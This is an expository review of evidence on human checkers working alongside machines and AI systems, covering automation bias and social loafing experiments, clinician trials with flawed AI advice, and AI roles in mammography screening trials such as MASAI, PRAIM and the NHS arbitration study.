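In many hospitals, a computer already does part of the second nurse's job. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's barcode, and the computer compares both with the electronic order. ISMP considers this more reliable than a second person for confirming the drug, the dose and the patient. It still prefers a person to check infusion pump settings and confirm that a line goes to the right place.

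There is little direct evidence comparing these methods. In 12 rural American hospitals, observers found that 9 of 10 errors reached the patient under double checks, 16 of 23 under single checks and 4 of 12 with barcode scanning. These numbers are far too small to rank the methods, but they are consistent with ISMP's advice. The paediatric intensive care unit may have lost nothing by dropping the second nurse because, as Patient Safety Solutions suggests, scanners and automatic dose calculations already covered much of what she checked.

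The same newsletter describes an error that scanning could not have caught. A doctor ordered 100 units of insulin for a patient who should have had 10. The nurse scanned the patient and the drug, and the computer correctly confirmed that everything matched the order. She thought about the dose only after giving the injection, and became suspicious. She tested the patient's blood sugar and gave glucose. The scanner's check was independent of the nurse, but both relied on the doctor's mistaken order.

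Software can also make the human check worse. In the intensive care unit, scanning a high-alert drug locked the computer until a second nurse signed, and finding a second nurse took an average of 7.5 minutes. The computer could not verify that she had looked at the drug before signing. In Sydney, the odds of a double check were 28% lower when nurses used electronic medication charts instead of paper, perhaps because two people had to log in.

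The bedside check for a blood transfusion mostly involves matching the label on the bag to the patient's wristband, and a scanner suits that task for the same reasons. It would also have the same weakness. If someone had put the wrong patient's name on the original blood sample, the laboratory could issue the wrong type of blood with a label that matched the wristband. A second nurse comparing the label and wristband would probably miss this too. ISMP's preference for scanning concerns medicines, so it doesn't show how many transfusion errors a scanner would prevent.

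### Cameras that watch for mix-ups

In an operating theatre, an anaesthetist may draw a drug from a vial into a syringe with no barcode check. *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* (Nsumba, Kaitesi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small computer, worn on the head, that recognises syringes, vials and labels and sounds a buzzer when they don't match. It was built for hospitals that can't afford barcode systems, and costs about $100, compared with at least $20,000 per facility for barcode systems.

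The team tried it in eight surgical sessions at a hospital in Uganda and recorded more than 20 hours of video. Clinicians found it comfortable, and it didn't disrupt their work. The pilot tested the hardware but didn't measure how many errors the system detected or how often it raised false alarms. Nsumba and colleagues cite earlier research on a different wearable-camera system, which caught more than 99% of errors (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of correct preparations (a specificity above 99%). Because real errors are rare, false alarms could still outnumber them. If sensitivity and specificity were both exactly 99%, and one in every 1,000 preparations had a mix-up, the buzzer would sound falsely about ten times for each real mix-up.

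Image recognition can also check tablets in a pharmacy, where the pharmacist compares the bottle's contents with the prescription. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (2026) cites recent models with accuracy above 98%, in a setting where dispensing error rates can exceed 1%. At those rates, false alarms could again outnumber real ones.

How the software presents its answer may matter as much as its accuracy. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which each pharmacist verified 100 medicines alone and 100 with AI help. The help included the system's opinion on whether the tablet's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched, and this appeared on the same screen as the images the pharmacist had to compare, so it primed the pharmacist's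 own check.

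## Laboratory experiments: how people check alongside a machine

A pharmacist who sees the software's result before comparing the tablets may reject a correct tablet because the software did, or may not look closely enough to notice a wrong one that the software passed. Both errors are forms of automation bias. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka calls the first an error of commission, in which people follow a machine's instruction or warning without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. The second is an error of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine failed to detect it. Omission errors matter more when a person checks after a machine, since that person is there to catch what the machine misses.

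Social loafing, by contrast, can occur even if the partner gives no advice. Researchers can isolate it by giving all participants the same machine and pairing some of them with a colleague. When the partner is a machine that marks problems, the two effects are hard to separate, because the machine's presence may reduce a person's effort and its marks may steer the person's attention.

### Faults that the machine misses

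In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students performed a simulated flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when either required a response. Half had an automated aid that announced all but six of the 100 events requiring a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

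The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. They underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Their low trust in the aid did not make them check it enough. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none.

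Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for the others. A manager who wanted the highest total score would keep the aid. But for a two-person rule, how often the person catches what the machine has missed matters most, and the total doesn't show that.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) measured this in a task closer to checking payments. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Twenty-two worked alone, while the other 20 received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks on the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images but missed five defects in the last 80.

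Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, a miss rate of about 34%. Students working alone found 4.2, a miss rate of about 15%. The miss rate was slightly more than twice as high for students working after the robot. The payment example in the theory section assumed that a person's miss rate would double, from 10% to 20%, after an AI system joined the check.

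This did not show in their visible behaviour. Students had to uncover each image piece by piece with the mouse, and both groups uncovered around 90% of it. By the end, both were spending about 11 seconds on an image, and they reported similar effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. If that is right, a company could not detect the problem by recording how long a checker keeps an invoice open.

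This experiment provides only suggestive evidence. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The robot did not inspect anything, and the design cannot show whether its supposed presence or its marks caused the difference. Cymek and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls just as well with a robot partner as alone.

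### Adding a second person

If one person relies too much on a machine, an organisation might add a second person to help monitor the machine. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs, using the same flying task and aid. In each pair, one student worked the controls while the other helped to monitor the screen and solved multiplication problems. The pairs did no better than the individuals. Across all the groups, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six opportunities for each.

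The multiplication problems may have weakened the second student's monitoring, though real co-pilots have other work too. In a related 2001 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, automation bias also persisted in two-person crews of pilots. However, Skitka notes that the pilot simulation had no comparable group of pilots flying alone, so it is weaker evidence about the value of a second person.

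Neither study measured how much each person checked. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, using 36 people in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. An automated controller displayed its diagnosis of a reaction chamber, and participants could verify it by opening two readings. They had 144 chances to do so over 48 minutes, while also doing two other tasks. People working alone fully verified 112 diagnoses on average, while those who believed a colleague was checking the same ones verified 85.

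Pairs verified an average of 125 different diagnoses between them, not significantly more than the 112 for a single person. If both members had kept up the solo rate and chosen their checks independently, they would have covered about 137. Because each member checked less, the pairs achieved only roughly half of the expected gain. Their checks overlapped no more than chance would predict, since two people who each made 85 checks independently would have covered only about 119.

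The controller in that experiment never failed, so the experiment could not show how many failures people would miss. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that measured this. People working in pairs cross-checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even a pair's combined results were no better than one person's. Everyone monitored the same kind of automation, so the cause was social loafing rather than automation bias.

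People may check less when their partner is reliable. Cymek and colleagues describe an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products, one after the other. When the first checker made almost no mistakes, the second checked less often as time went on and missed more defects than someone working alone. An organisation that buys a more accurate AI checker could therefore lose some of the benefit if the human working with it checks less.

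### Experts who receive wrong advice

Most of these participants were students, who might defer to a machine because they didn't know the task well. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Before rating each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

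*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results by experience.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was usually wrong after a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were invented for the experiment, and their error rate of 12 in 40 would be far too high for a working system. The study is therefore better evidence of how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a radiologist than of how many cancers an AI system would cause a clinic to miss.

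A language model's fluent explanation may also make a mistake seem more credible. A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this risk among doctors whose training should have put them on their guard. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into some of the other group's suggestions.

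About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Making the AI optional and training people to use it did not prevent the harm. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a tenfold rise in probability would require a very low starting point). Wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were unaided.

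### Whether the pair beats the AI system alone

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis compared human–AI combinations with whichever of the two performed better alone. This is a stricter test than comparing people with and without AI help, which can't show whether the person adds anything to the AI. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, which include most checking.

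Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with physicians and GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either the model and conventional resources or conventional resources only. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, but the physicians who could use it gained very little of that advantage.

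Later trials are more favourable to AI help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients but took longer, and a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether physicians saw its opinion before or after forming their own. The combination did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. The same review cites pooled results in which clinicians using language models did better on several measures than clinicians without them, but warns of bias in the studies and of publication bias.

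In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 dermatology physicians with CORA, a system that retrieves medical texts, answers a question and cites its sources. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

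The published counts show who was right before the physicians saw CORA's answer.

| 736 answers | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong | 171 | 44 |

CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five points more than the physicians after they had seen its advice, so they would have scored higher by copying its every answer. But copying would have wasted their own knowledge, because they were right in 48 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong. The correlation between their errors and CORA's was only about 0.15, half of what the payment example assumed for a person and an AI system. The correlation would differ with other questions, but here the two separate opinions clearly contained information that was missing from the physicians' final answers.

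A two-person rule could preserve more of it. Suppose a hospital acted only when the physician's first answer matched CORA's, and sent every disagreement to another doctor. At most 44 wrong answers, or 6% of cases, would go through without further review, compared with 128 wrong final answers when the physicians settled disagreements themselves. An adviser whom the physician can overrule is a much weaker safeguard than a second party whose disagreement stops the act. But the rule would require at least 219 referrals, about 30% of the cases, and the other doctor would also make mistakes.

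### Hiding the AI's answer until the person has decided

The benefit of that rule depends on keeping the physician's first answer. Answering first makes the initial judgement independent, but people may still abandon it once they see the machine's. In the 48 cases where the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 (about 35%).

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts likewise estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts followed the AI across a clinically relevant threshold of 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases but abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38.

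In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong AI advice overturned an expert's correct judgement in 38 of 560 cases, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where such a reversal was possible. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

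These results don't rule out a benefit from answering first. The 2026 trial in *AI Consilium* found an average improvement over conventional resources with either order, but that doesn't establish which order protects better against wrong advice. Answering first also takes time, because the person must do a full examination before the AI can save any work. Even in Goh's trial, where physicians could consult the model whenever they liked, they averaged 519 seconds per case with it and 565 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

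For a payment, the equivalent would be a clerk who reads the invoice and records a decision before the software displays its own. If the clerk may then change the decision freely, the software's answer still primes the check, only later. The company can get an independent check by having the software lock the clerk's first decision and refer disagreements to someone else, but this adds a second examination and extra referrals.

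### Explanations, confidence displays and accountability

An organisation could instead show the machine's answer immediately, with something to help the person judge it. Evidence that only looks convincing can make matters worse. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians accepted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% otherwise. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians resisted its answer 92% of the time if no citation seemed to support it, but 35% of the time if one did, though that last figure comes from only 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible.

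Other kinds of explanation have had limited success too. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

A confidence display gives the person less to read. In a 2026 randomised trial, Sheikh, Alizai and their colleagues tested one on 72 AI-trained physicians, who evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes a display that shows the model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a display can direct attention to mistakes only if confidence tends to be low when the model is wrong, because a mistake made with high confidence would get a reassuring colour.

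Simply telling people to check has worked poorly. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, neither adding the word "Verify" to every automated instruction nor training students that they must verify each one had a measurable effect on errors. Training that explained automation bias and its two forms reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under the usual training, but made no difference to omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a journal article. A warning about bias may help people question an instruction in front of them, but it gives them no information about where to look when the machine has flagged nothing.

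Holding people accountable has produced mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some pilots accountable for their performance in flight simulations and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had not appeared. A checker's report of what she examined is therefore weak evidence that she examined it, even if she is honest.

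Cymek had more success in 2018 by telling members of a pair to expect feedback on their individual performance. Each member then checked about as much, and found about as many failures, as a person working alone, and the pair together outperformed a single person. Expecting feedback added no step to the task, though people who stopped loafing had to spend more time checking. To make the expectation credible, an employer would have to know what each person caught and missed, which is difficult when real faults are rare.

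### When errors are rare

Laboratory participants meet many more machine errors than most workers would. In the last part of the circuit-board experiment, the robot missed one defect for every 16 images. In the earlier payment example, 100 out of 100,000 payments are faulty. An AI checker that misses 5% of the faulty payments would let five through, and a clerk who reviews 100 payments a day would meet one of these about every 200 working days.

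The total harm from wrong advice would therefore be much smaller than in the laboratory. But the clerk could also be less likely to catch any particular mistake, since months of correct answers would give her little reason to doubt the next one. In the chemical-plant simulation, people with a partner checked slightly less as the 48 minutes passed, while people working alone checked slightly more. Experiments lasting an hour or two can't measure how much motivation people lose over longer, routine shifts with little feedback. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* quotes Onnasch, one of the circuit-board researchers, as saying that the loss tends to be far greater on such shifts.

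There are also reasons to expect better results at work. Professionals have more at stake, since an accountant who approves a fraud may lose her job, while a student who misses a scratch on a picture harms nobody. They can also ask questions that a written case doesn't allow. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks rather than consultations as they unfold. The experiments are more useful for comparing arrangements, such as individual and shared feedback, than for predicting a miss rate, so it would be a mistake to use the 34% from the circuit boards directly in a bank's risk model.

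Planting errors could address both the rarity of mistakes and the lack of feedback. If the company inserted one fake faulty payment among every 200, the clerk would see one every other day, and her workload would rise by about half a percent. The company would learn her miss rate and could give her the individual feedback that worked in Cymek's experiment. To measure how well she catches the AI checker's mistakes, the company would have to plant payments that the AI had wrongly passed, or show a false AI approval beside other planted payments.

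None of these experiments tested planted errors as a remedy, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Frequent errors alone don't keep people alert. Skitka's students met 12 missed or wrong prompts in every 100 events and still relied on the aid. Feedback may therefore matter more than the planted errors themselves. Clerks might also learn to recognise the fakes, particularly if the company makes them all by changing a digit in the account number. A clerk who catches most of those might still miss a forged invoice with the right account number for the wrong company.

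## Screening trials: AI as one of two mammogram readers

Breast-screening trials avoid some of the weaknesses of laboratory experiments. The readers are professionals doing their normal work, and cancers occur at their usual rate of roughly five to ten per 1,000 women screened. Researchers can also count many of the cancers that both readers missed, because some women with missed cancers develop symptoms before their next screening.

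### Double reading and arbitration

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German programme. Two radiologists separately examine four X-ray images of each woman, two of each breast. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets the all-clear. If either does, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference, and the programme recalls the woman for further tests only if the suspicion remains after the discussion.

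*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Some NHS readers are specially trained radiographers, and the NHS uses arbitration instead of the German conference. Some centres arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others also review recalls that both readers agree on.

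Double reading with arbitration finds 6–15% more cancers, according to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*. An audit of one unit in Northern Ireland, by Robinson and Johnston in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), shows that the gain comes from cancers that only one of the two readers catches. Over two years, arbiters discussed 815 women on whom the readers had disagreed. They recalled 312, of whom 40 had cancer.

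Arbiters can also mistakenly decide that a cancer one reader has spotted is harmless. The joint-miss formula doesn't include such cases, just as it doesn't include those where nurses noticed an error but didn't stop it.

All this takes a lot of skilled staff time, and the second reading is an obvious place to save some of it. Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028.

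### Where the AI system can go

An AI system can enter this process in several ways, and a programme can combine them.

| Role of the AI system | People who read each mammogram | When a reader sees the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Separate second reader | One | Not before arbitration |
| Triage | One or two, depending on the AI's score | Depends on the design |
| Visible aid | One or two | While reading |
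| Safety net | Usually two | After passing an image that the AI finds suspicious |
| Sole reader of low-risk images | None for those images | Never |

An AI system used as a separate second reader comes closest to a human–AI pair with independent checks. In triage, the AI system's output determines whether a second person reads the mammogram. Showing the output to readers as an aid doesn't change the number of readers, but it primes their judgment.

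Software that marks suspicious spots for the reader has a mixed record. More than 83% of US facilities adopted an older generation of it, but later studies raised doubts about whether it improved screening. When the NHS tested one such system as an alternative to double reading, recalls rose significantly.

Modern software makes fewer false marks, but it can still lead readers to dismiss a cancer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists assessed 758 examinations with and without AI support. After consensus discussion, they caught 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. The AI helped them find 16 cancers they had missed without it, but they missed 39 they had found without it. AI support also cut wrongful recalls of healthy women from 33% to 14%. Half of the examinations showed cancer, which probably made the radiologists far more suspicious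 than usual, so the AI may only have returned their suspicion towards its usual level.

### MASAI: software that decides how many people read

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) provides the strongest evidence because it was randomised. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. After 19 exclusions, 53,043 women remained in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group.

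The software, called Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The radiologists also had the software's output to help them as they read.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44%. Standard screening needs two readings per woman, so the AI group needed about 1.1, and most women had just one human reader.

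The main question was whether this led to more missed cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They also reported sensitivity (here, the share of cancers caught) and specificity (the share of healthy women not recalled).

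| Outcome | AI-supported screening (95% confidence interval) | Double reading (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

About 82 women had interval cancers under the AI arrangement, compared with about 93 under double reading. Gommers and colleagues had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they would accept the AI arrangement only if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than under double reading. The estimated rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement passed narrowly.

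The trial did not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers, although the news site ecancer reported the 12% difference as a reduction. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a decrease of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues reported these counts only descriptively.

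The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant and came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000, but they fell by only 0.2. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found after that, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

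MASAI did not test AI as an independent second reader. A radiologist who read an image alone could know that the software had scored it below 10, because that score was the reason for having only one reader. If the software underrated a tumour, only one radiologist read the image, and the low score could reassure that radiologist.

How often this could happen depends on the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of what appears to be the same product. Version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. Under MASAI's rule, only one person would have read the other 13%. Most of those tumours may be easy for a radiologist to see, and MASAI's overall results suggest that single readers coped. But the trial tested triage and the visible aid together, so it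 can't show how either would perform alone.

### PRAIM: both people stay

Germany's PRAIM study, reported by Eisemann and colleagues, kept both human readers and gave them software from the company Vara. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal and provided a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. In those cases, a radiologist read the images first. The software then showed an alert marking the suspicious area only if she had judged the images unsuspicious, and she could change her mind or reject the alert.

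This resembles the answer-first arrangement from the laboratory experiments. Alerts appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist may have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists did not accept, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up.

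Overall, the estimated detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the gain in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. In MASAI, by contrast, sensitivity was better with AI for invasive cancers but not for those in situ.

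PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the images tagged as normal, then switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because the new one could not at first enlarge all four images together. This put more of the cancers in the comparison group, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so the statistical adjustment more than doubled the gap. A placebo analysis that should have shown no effect showed almost none, which supports the adjustment. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

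The "normal" tag also primes radiologists. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the others. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. Radiologists in the comparison group did not use the software's viewer. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software also classified as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000.

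Automation bias would produce that difference, but so might chance or the way radiologists chose their cases. The AI group recalled slightly more of the women with a "normal" tag, so its radiologists were not automatically clearing these images. Both radiologists used the AI viewer for 107,769 women, so a wrong tag could influence both and make their errors more correlated, even though each read the images separately.

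### AI as a separate reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, a 2023 Swedish study, Karin Dembrower and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute had two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, an examination with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Every woman therefore had three readings, and the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women.

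One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. The senior researcher, Fredrik Strand, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that these findings and MASAI's early results made it "safe to say" that AI could assist and replace radiologists' readings. Gommers was more cautious about the full MASAI results, saying in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that the trial does not support replacing health professionals but may justify using AI to reduce their workload. Both positions are compatible with removing one reading while people still decide every recall.

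*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a Scottish study that used AI as an extra reader after two human readers had finished. The software examined mammograms from 10,889 women in the NHS Grampian area. The readers saw its result only when it flagged a woman for recall and they had already decided not to recall her.

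This happened in 1,345 cases. The reviewers looked again, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had detected. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration without a recall, so a second discussion, with the AI's mark on the image, changed the outcome. The extra reviews took 30 seconds or less in 63% of cases.

De Vries and colleagues also used the results to simulate other arrangements. In the one they preferred, a second person would not read the images if the first reader and the AI had separately decided against a recall, but the AI could still trigger an extra review. This would have found 10.4% more cancers than double reading, with about the same number of recalls. It would have reduced human readings by 31% if one person handled each extra review, or by 19% if three did.

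The simulation assumes that the first reader would work in the same way after learning that there might be no second reader. In the laboratory, people checked more when they had no partner, but less when their partner was reliable. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether readers would change how they work. They also don't yet have the three years of follow-up needed to count interval cancers. The evaluation took place in a separate workspace to keep it independent of the software's maker, though some of the researchers worked for the company.

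### When arbiters overrule the AI

An AI system can find more cancers than a human second reader and still make almost no difference to patients, because people decide what to do about the cases it flags. Warren and colleagues tested this with old mammograms from two London screening centres. One arm used the two people who had originally read the images, and in the other, Google's AI system replaced the second reader. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases.

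The researchers knew who had developed cancer over the following 39 months. The counts below follow from the percentages they published.

| Type of cancer | Two people: flagged | Two people: kept after arbitration | Person and AI: flagged | Person and AI: kept after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
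| Found at the next screening (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the human–AI pair had flagged 70 more cancers than the human pair. After arbitration, the lead fell to nine, and the difference in sensitivity was no longer statistically significant. Specificity was about the same in both arms, so the AI was an adequate substitute for the second person, but it did not lead to earlier detection.

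The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended a recall. Most of these were difficult, since 80 were interval cancers or cancers found at the next screening. For 84 of the women, the researchers knew where the tumour was. The AI had marked only the tumour in 24 of these cases, the tumour along with other areas in 20, and the wrong place in 36. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one but not the other. Arbiters had good reason to doubt a wrongly placed mark, even though the woman did have cancer.

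They also had earlier mammograms for three-quarters of the 93 women, which the AI system did not use. A reader might reasonably judge a suspicious area harmless if it had looked the same three years before. In Grampian, too, lack of change since the previous mammogram was the most common reason for rejecting the AI's suggestion. The software drew boxes around suspicious areas but did not show how confident it was about each one.

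The arbiters were usually right to overrule the AI. It flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer for recall, and the arbiters rejected 2,307 of those recalls. For each correct flag they rejected, they spared about 25 women unnecessary tests. A rule that no one could overrule the AI would have found more tumours, but it would also have caused more unnecessary recalls than many programmes would accept.

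The flags before arbitration also make the AI look somewhat better than it was. Interval cancers were, by definition, cases that the original screening had not recalled, so the human pair was bound to do poorly on them. The arbiters were reviewing old cases, so their decisions did not affect patients. They might be slower to dismiss a flag if a woman's treatment depended on it.

Resolving disagreements also takes some of the time the AI saves. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that discussed only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that already discussed every recall. Warren and colleagues still estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

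Studies that only simulate arbitration can therefore mislead. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which replacing the second reader with the same Google system increased detection by 17.7%. Warren and colleagues found no significant increase when people made the arbitration decisions, though the two studies used different groups of women.

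They suggest giving arbiters a confidence value for each mark, letting the software use earlier mammograms, and telling readers which of its past flags turned out to be cancer. Another option is to recall a woman without arbitration when the AI's confidence value is very high. The software could then send her for further tests without a human's agreement, which none of these studies allowed.

A much larger British trial could show how arbiters behave with real patients. Warren and colleagues listed the EDITH trial among upcoming tests of AI in screening. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes what appears to be the same trial as a test of whether software can replace the second reader, with 700,000 women at 30 sites. If EDITH's published results cover only how many cancers the AI flags, they will leave out arbitration, the step that removed most of the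 advantage in London.

### Images that no person reads

Once an AI system performs as well as one reader, a programme might consider letting it read some mammograms alone. In the NHS data, Google's system caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and was slightly more likely to flag healthy women. Both detection rates are low because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. However, these data compare the system with one reader, not with two readers and arbitration. ScreenTrustCAD is more relevant because it compared AI alone with two radiologists and found them on a par.

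Eisemann and colleagues simulated a narrower use of AI alone, in which every German examination tagged as normal received an immediate all-clear with no human reading. This would have removed 56.7% of the reading work. The estimated detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls were 15% lower. However, this approach would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, all of which radiologists had found despite a "normal" tag.

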